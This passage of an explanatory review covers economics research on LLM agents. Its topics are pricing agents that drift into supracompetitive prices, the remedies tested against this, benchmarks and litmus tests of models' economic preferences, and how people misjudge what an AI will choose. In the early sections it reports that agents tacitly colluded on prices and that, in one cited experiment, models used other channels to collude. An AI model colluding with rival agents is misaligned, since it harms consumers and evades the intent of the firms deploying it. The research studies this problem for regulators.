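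Later tests have supported the effect of wording more than the general claim of high prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the original instructions. The profit wording again led to higher prices, and 76 per cent of runs with that wording ended above the Nash price. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was below the Nash price. The consultancy Keystone reports that advanced LLM agents priced at competitive levels in a small test.

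Fish and colleagues ran pricing contests only between two firms. Keppo and colleagues varied the number of firms, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22 per cent above the Nash level with two firms, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Apart from the rise at three, this is roughly what textbook theory predicts. Lee's four DeepSeek firms priced about 13 per cent above the Nash level, close to Keppo and colleagues' 11 per cent, but his four Claude firms priced 44 per cent above it. The number of firms therefore matters, but no particular number guarantees competitive prices.

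Keppo and colleagues also made the two firms unequal. When one agent's instructions gave it a short time horizon, the price increase shrank from 22 to 10 per cent, and when both had short horizons it disappeared. This contrasts with the earlier finding that a stated preference for early profits changed nothing, perhaps because an explicit horizon is a stronger instruction. When one agent had less data on its competitor's past prices, the increase shrank to 7 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

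The information agents received also affected prices in tests by Bichler and colleagues. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the period-by-period record with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change they tried. Agents with both restrictions priced much closer to the competitive level. The original experiment gave its agents every recent price, which makes tacit collusion unusually easy, though many online sellers can see their rivals' prices.

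Bichler and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that language models, unlike Q-learning programs, are hard for rivals to exploit. When an agent like those of Fish and colleagues faced a fast-learning conventional program that could see its prices, the program undercut it slightly and took 71 per cent of the two firms' combined profit over 300 periods. The agent stopped charging a high price only after about 200 periods. A firm might still choose such an agent because it does well against slower programs.

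Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one time horizon. They also can't say what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars. In response to the objection that their setup is artificial, they argue that real markets could be worse, because their agents could communicate only through prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Field evidence is still missing. According to Keppo and colleagues, firms began using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist.

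### What regulators could do about it

In the abstract of the 2024 version, Fish and colleagues wrote of a need for antitrust regulation of algorithmic pricing. The latest version, posted in March 2026 but dated March 2025 on its title page, refers instead to "unique challenges to any future regulation", wording they were already using when Fish spoke at Harvard in April 2025. They also made their claim about the agents more careful. In the abstract for a talk by Shorrer, on the University of Manchester's *MET Seminar* (2025) page, the agents "autonomously collude", while in the current abstract they reach supracompetitive prices and profits. Fish and colleagues no longer say that new rules are needed, but they still call the results a serious concern.

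Their main worry is merchants who act in good faith. A shopkeeper could ask ChatGPT whether it would help her collude, and it would say no, as it did when they asked in October 2024. If she and her competitors then let it set their prices, they could all end up charging high prices without intending to. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and here there would be none. Inspecting the instructions may not reveal the problem either, since the wording about profit looks harmless. Fish and colleagues add that antitrust cases about such agents could end up in the training data of later models and make the problem worse, but this is speculation.

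Garra tested some remedies, with seven runs for each wording. Under the profit wording, prices without a remedy were 57 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. A hidden penalty that grew with overcharging reduced it to 8 per cent, though the agents never learned the rule. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed the agents below the Nash price, but a regulator can't easily create a new competitor.

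Keppo and colleagues propose limiting data sharing between competitors and encouraging them to use different kinds of algorithm. Lee's findings on mixed markets complicate the second proposal and make it harder to decide which firm to blame for high prices. Gemini agents pulled prices up, but the Claude and DeepSeek agents alongside them charged slightly less and earned more. An authority that pursued the firm with the biggest gains could therefore target one that had only followed another firm's price increases.

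Strict rules would also have drawbacks. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority points out in *AI and collusion* (2026) that automated pricing can lower firms' costs and make it easier for new ones to enter a market, which may increase competition.

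## How does he measure what AI agents choose, and what people expect of them?

The pricing agents' behaviour changed a lot with the model and the wording, so a firm would want to test a model before relying on it. Shorrer's two other AI papers are relevant here, as one builds tests of what models can do and prefer, and the other measures how well people guess what an AI will choose for them. As of February 2026, dblp listed no newer AI paper by Shorrer, and Fish's page lists no other AI work with him.

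*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) introduces benchmarks for tasks that have a right answer, such as finding the most profitable price, and "litmus tests" for tasks that involve a trade-off on which reasonable people could disagree.

### Three jobs with hidden rules

In each benchmark, an agent has 100 periods to work out how its environment behaves. It takes one action per period and, like the pricing agents, carries over only its notes and the record of past results.

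In the procurement task, the agent buys equipment on a budget to support as many workers as possible. It sees the price of every deal but not how effective each product is. The formula for the number of workers supported multiplies the totals for different categories of equipment, so a plan that skips a category supports nobody. The score is the agent's best plan as a share of the best possible one.

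In the pricing task, the agent sells up to ten products and has no competitor. Demand drifts steadily or moves in cycles, so a good price soon goes out of date. The score is the agent's profit over the last 50 periods as a share of the maximum.

The scheduling task comes from market design. The agent must find a stable matching between workers and tasks without seeing anyone's preferences. It proposes an assignment, and the program names one or more pairs that would rather be matched with each other. Suppose the agent gives Ana task 1 and Ben task 2, and the program names Ana and task 2. The agent can then infer that Ana prefers task 2 to task 1 and ranks above Ben for task 2. At the hard level there are 50 workers, and the program names at most five such pairs per period. A stable matching scores 100, and an assignment no better than a random one scores 0.

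Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. These are the average scores at the hard level:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
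| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

Newer models generally did better. The fitted trend is a gain of 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. There are only eight models, so the two newest have a large influence on these figures. In scheduling, the other six all scored below 46.

In 1976, Donald Knuth described a simple rule that takes only a few lines of code: pick one of the unhappy pairs at random, match them, and repeat. Fish and colleagues found that this rule scores 76.0 at the hard level of the scheduling task, higher than six of the eight models.

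Weaker models often proposed assignments that repeated a problem they had already heard about. In their notes, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote about preferences equally often, but GPT-4.1 mostly recorded single comparisons, while GPT-5 combined them into longer rankings. In pricing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview worked out how demand was moving and followed the best price closely in 10 of the 12 easiest runs, while GPT-5 mostly searched near its current price.

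A score of 70 in procurement means supporting 30 per cent fewer workers than the budget allows. Fish and colleagues suggest that a business with thin margins might need a score above 90 or 95. They deliberately kept their instructions plain, though, and a firm could probably get better results from the same models by tailoring the instructions.

### Why each litmus test gives three scores

In the patience test, a model chooses, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. The experimenters vary the sum and the wait, and ask each question 20 times. A model that chooses to wait a year only when the later sum is at least $105 is acting as if the interest rate were about 5 per cent. The litmus score is the rate that best fits all the model's choices.

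That number could be meaningless if the model chose erratically or couldn't do the arithmetic. The reliability score therefore measures how closely the choices fit the rate, with a score of 1 for perfect consistency and 0.5 for random choices. For the competency score, the experimenters tell the model which interest rate the user wants and count how often its choices match that rate.

The second litmus test sets efficiency against equality. Over 30 periods, the model assigns four workers to tasks of different sizes. Pay depends only on the size of the task, but the best worker brings in 19 times as much revenue from a given task as the worst. Giving the big tasks to the best workers maximises the company's revenue, while equalising pay reduces it by roughly 30 per cent. The instructions include both goals but no guidance on how to weigh them.

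A litmus score of 0 means equal pay and 1 means maximum revenue. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across 18 runs. Competency measures how well the model does when it has only one of the two goals. In this selection from the 16 models, the last three columns are for the efficiency test:

| Model | Implied interest rate | Litmus score | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
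| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

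Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equality, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned towards revenue. Gemini 1.5 Pro struggled even with a single goal, so its score of 0.33 may partly reflect a lack of skill. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent and averaged 0.19, but all its runs ended either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it usually favoured equality and occasionally favoured revenue. Its reliability of 0.65 is worse than it looks, because scores between 0 and 1 can hardly have a standard deviation above 0.5.

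Gemini 3 Pro Preview was also unusually impatient over short waits, with an implied interest rate of 24.8 per cent for one month. In one trial it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that $5 wasn't worth the bother of waiting. This reasoning is as much about hassle as about time, and the implied interest rate can't separate the two.

The third litmus test reuses the two-firm pricing game, with 0 for the Nash price and 1 for the monopoly price. GPT-4o scored 0.71, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.14 and GPT-5 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29, but it failed all three trials of finding the best price without a competitor, so its score is hard to interpret. Fish and colleagues call these results preliminary. GPT-5.2's prices in the original experiment work out at about 0.7 on this scale, so GPT-5's low score doesn't show that newer models have stopped overcharging.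 GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer in that experiment, which also had a different set-up.

### Do the scores predict behaviour elsewhere?

Fish and colleagues first checked whether a trivial change to the question would change the scores by adding a user's name to the one-year patience question. They tried 36 names on six models. The model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in implied interest rates, and the name had no significant effect overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was a small exception, with an average rate of 13.0 per cent for typically female names and 12.3 per cent for typically male ones.

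This is reassuring about names, but a sensible model's answer should depend little on a name anyway. In the pricing experiment, changing what the instructions emphasised had a large effect, and the name check doesn't rule out a similar effect here.

They then looked for a link with political bias. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had asked Americans to rate the political slant of models' answers, and every model came out as leaning towards the Democrats. When Fish and colleagues averaged the scores by company, the companies whose models preferred equality more strongly also had the larger slant. An October 2025 study by OpenAI is consistent with this pattern. OpenAI found less political bias in the GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and the GPT-5 models also put less weight on equality in the litmus test.

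The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The first comparison covers only four companies, and Google's average includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that had trouble with the task. Neither comparison involves a model making a real economic decision. Fish and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend using the scores mainly to rank models. They don't conclude from Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score of 0.69 that the model would put efficiency first in every setting.

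### What people expect an AI to choose

Fish and colleagues suggest that litmus tests could help users who wrongly assume that an AI shares their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people make this assumption. They use "alignment" to mean how closely an AI's choices match those people would make for themselves, a narrower meaning than is usual in AI safety.

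In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person made nine choices with small sums at stake: two wagers, a choice about waiting for money, four decisions about sharing with a stranger, and two strategic games. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the other, whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

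The participants then read the exact instructions a chatbot had received and predicted its average choice in the same problems, plus one new one. Each prediction within 10 per cent of the true answer earned 10 cents. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, though the participants didn't know which model it was. These are some of the averages, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent unless marked otherwise:

| Problem | People's choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
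|---|---|---|---|
| Give away some of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Bet some of 200 on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Bet some of 100 on a 35% chance of 3 times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Least they would take in 60 days over 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and his colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They measure it on a scale where 0 means the prediction matches people's average choice and 1 means it matches the AI's, and the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The scale ignores direction, so it understates the participants' error in one case. On the 35 per cent bet, they expected the AI to stake more than they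 did, but it staked much less, and the result was still 0.15.

People's predictions also leaned towards their own choices, which He and colleagues call self-projection. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant typically predicted that the AI would give 3 or 4 more. Across the nine problems, the equivalent figure ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 for every 10.

The experimenters included the new problem, about sharing 200 tokens, because participants might simply have repeated their earlier answers. People who had been generous in the other sharing problems expected the AI to be generous in this one too. Participants' choices about risk explained much less of their predictions.

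People who don't know what an AI will choose can reasonably use their own choices as a guide, but everyone was predicting the same answers from the same model, so people with different tastes couldn't all be right. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants relied on their own choices about as much as those predicting the AI had, yet their average predictions were far more accurate. So people use themselves as a guide when predicting other people too, and the larger error in predicting the AI comes from expecting it to behave like a typical person.

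Experience with AI didn't clearly help. People who used AI at least two days a week projected slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who hadn't. Neither frequent users nor paying subscribers made more accurate predictions. The 11 per cent of participants who copied text from the page made errors about 15 per cent smaller, perhaps because some of them asked an AI. The study only compared people who already used AI to different degrees, so it doesn't show whether teaching people about a particular model would help.

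The waiting problem also casts doubt on how well litmus scores carry over to other questions. In that problem, GPT-4o wanted about 17 per cent more money to wait an extra month, but its choices over a month in the patience test implied only about 1 per cent. The patience test used stakes of $100 instead of 15 cents and a different form of question, and He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. Even so, the more than tenfold difference suggests that an implied interest rate is not a fixed property of a model.

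### How a better AI can leave people worse off

He and colleagues put both kinds of projection into one formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × the AI's true bias

The bias is the AI's choice minus the average human choice. Someone with perfect beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1, so the formula gives the AI's actual choice. A higher ρ means more self-projection, and a lower r means more anthropomorphic projection.

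Suppose people give away 40 tokens on average, the AI gives 50, so its bias is 10, and Dana would give 60. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, Dana predicts that the AI will give 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 53. She expects it to give 7 tokens less than she would, but it gives 10 less. Eli, who would give only 20, predicts 33. He expects the AI to give 13 tokens more than he would, but it gives 30 more.

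Such errors matter when people decide what to delegate. Take a user facing a decision whose details she hasn't studied, and suppose for simplicity that everyone has the same tastes. Her loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal one. She has three options:

- Her usual answer costs nothing to give and loses 100 on average.
- Studying the problem leads her to the ideal answer but costs her 150 in time and effort.
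- Delegating is free, but she bears the loss from the AI's error.

With r = 0.3, she expects only three-tenths of the AI's real error. This is what happens as the AI improves:

| AI's real error | Error she expects | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Her real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 144 | Gives her usual answer | 100 |
| 30 | 9 | 81 | Delegates | 900 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Delegates | 25 |

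When the AI's error falls from 40 to 30, her loss rises from 100 to 900 because she starts delegating to it. She could tell that the original version was too inaccurate to use. The improved version is still much worse than her usual answer, but she thinks it is better. If she had delegated all along, the improvement would have cut her loss from 1,600 to 900. Someone with correct beliefs would use neither version and would start delegating only once the AI's error fell below 10.

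Under self-projection, more unusual tastes can also protect a user from trusting the AI too much. Suppose the AI is perfect for the average person, ρ is 0.5, and the other numbers stay the same. A user whose tastes are 18 away from the average expects the AI to miss by 9, so he delegates and loses 324. A user whose tastes are 22 away expects it to miss by 11, so he keeps to his usual answer and loses only 100.

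The experiment measured beliefs, and nobody in it delegated a decision, so the harm remains a theoretical prediction. GPT-4o is also only one model, and he and his colleagues say that newer ones may come closer to what people expect. They found large differences even among models of the time. On the 35 per cent bet, Gemini 1.5 Pro staked all 100 tokens and GPT-4o staked 12. With three other models as the benchmark, predictions were closer to the AI's choice than to human choices in 5 of 27 comparisons.

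Shorrer and his colleagues expect self-projection to last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses. Even an AI that knows a lot about its user will miss some of her tastes and circumstances, and she may assume it has accounted for them. They leave open whether people will learn to correct for this, and whether an AI should sometimes hand the decision back to the user.
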